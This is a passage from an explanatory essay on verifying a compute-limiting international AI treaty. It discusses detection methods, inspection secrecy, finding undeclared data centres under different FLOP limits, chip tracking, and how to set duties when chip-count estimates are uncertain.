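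Baker and colleagues describe six separate ways to detect a violation. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies. States probably couldn't rely on the technical methods yet, although they look more precise. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that the vast majority of the methods they studied still need years of research.

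Whistleblower programmes could begin sooner. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so a large secret project would have to trust many people. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people needed. Automation has started, at least in programming: Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on a company filing. Data centres would still need builders, electricians and suppliers.

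### Secrets and intrusion

A developer's most valuable secrets are its model weights and code, and inspectors would need to run tests on both. Baker and colleagues suggest running them on a jointly guarded computer cluster. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, while the developer would guard the room and control what left it, which might be only a "pass" or "fail" result. A chip feature called Confidential Computing could do something similar without a special building, but its security record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024.

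A list of data centres could also serve as a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. This is a fair reply for large data centres, which satellites can see anyway, but it is less convincing for small military sites, where a state could object to inspections as North Korea did. Blix replied that military equipment doesn't exempt a site from inspection, but that inspectors can agree on arrangements to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

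Inspections could also spread to ordinary computer users. Baker and colleagues count 100 powerful gaming cards as equal to about 33 H100s, so a treaty that covered clusters of a few dozen chips might have to cover gamers too. They therefore limit their proposals to thousands of chips. They also warn that verification could centralise power, and they advise against developing better lie detectors for interviews because governments could abuse them.

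A treaty can avoid much of the secrecy problem by basing duties only on how many chips a state has. Baker and colleagues point out that a limit on ownership requires no check on what the chips are doing, so nobody has to show inspectors a model. The treaty would then depend almost entirely on finding undeclared chips, which may be the hardest task.

### Undeclared sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites and other methods can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Smaller sites are harder to find, since one with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. Concealment would make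 larger sites harder to find too.

How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would ban training runs above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Limit, FLOP | Time for 1,000 hidden H100s to reach it | Time for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 10 months | 29 days |
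| 10^27 | 80 years | 8 years |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and co-authors, proposes the lowest limit. A site too small for satellites to identify could break that limit in a month, but the same site would be harmless under a limit of 10^27. However, better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so any fixed limit becomes less protective over time. Lowering the limit in response makes hidden sites a bigger problem.

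Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and finding one hidden site might not be enough because several could be linked to train a single model. Tracking would work much better for future chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million untraced. That guess includes chips with small, lawful owners, so it is a loose upper limit on the size of any secret cluster.

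The draft treaty would also use interviews, whistleblowers and sting operations against people trying to buy unmonitored chips. These could help uncover chips hidden in unusual places, such as underwater data centers. Teague (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, notes that it is unclear whether underwater sites large enough for frontier training are feasible. Baker and colleagues add that few companies know how to build them, so a state that hired one would create potential witnesses.

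A state could also combine a small hidden cluster with a little undeclared work at known sites. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for each at half the treaty's limit, so that two undetected violations can't add up to a large one. When evidence is ambiguous, they propose gradual steps similar to the IAEA's approach to North Korea: request an explanation, investigate the suspicious site, then ask for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the state switch off its chips during the investigation. North Korea's example suggests that a treaty should set the consequences of refusal in advance.

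### The midpoint or the upper end?

Inspectors may still be left with a wide estimate. The imaginary treaty from earlier imposes $500 million in yearly duties on states with more than 1 million H100-equivalents. Suppose outsiders estimate that one state has 900,000, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.35 million. If the errors are log-normal, the state has about a one-in-three chance of being over the threshold.

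Here the midpoint is the central estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. A rule based on the midpoint would exempt the state, while one based on the upper end would impose the duties. Kyoto's method falls between them. The last two columns show where the duties would begin for any state with an equally uncertain estimate.

| Rule | Figure used for this state | Duties? | Central estimate at which duties begin | Chance of being over 1 million at that point |
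|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 900,000 | No | 1 million | 50% |
| Kyoto's one-in-four level | 1.06 million | Yes | about 850,000 | 25% |
| Upper end | 1.35 million | Yes | about 670,000 | 5% |

The midpoint rule treats wrongly exempting a state as just as bad as wrongly imposing a duty on it. The upper-end rule imposes duties on states that have a 95 percent chance of being below the threshold, so on these numbers it makes sense only if a wrongful exemption is 19 times as bad as a wrongful duty. At Kyoto's level, a wrongful exemption would have to be 3 times as bad.

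However, the upper-end rule gives states a better reason to open their data centres to inspectors. Suppose this state really has 900,000 H100-equivalents and lets inspectors count them to within 5 percent. The upper end would fall to 945,000, and the state would save $500 million a year. Under the midpoint rule, it would gain nothing from an inspection, and a state that really had 1.1 million would have a strong reason to refuse one, because the mistaken estimate of 900,000 would keep it exempt.

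But the upper-end rule gives rivals a reason to exaggerate the uncertainty. If they persuaded the treaty body to widen the interval, they could impose duties on a state without any evidence that it had more chips. The state should therefore have a chance to correct the estimate before the duties apply, as it would under Kyoto, and the estimators should not work for a rival. For benefits awarded at the same threshold, such as a council seat, the treaty should use the lower end of the interval. Otherwise, states would have a reason to keep inspectors out to look bigger.
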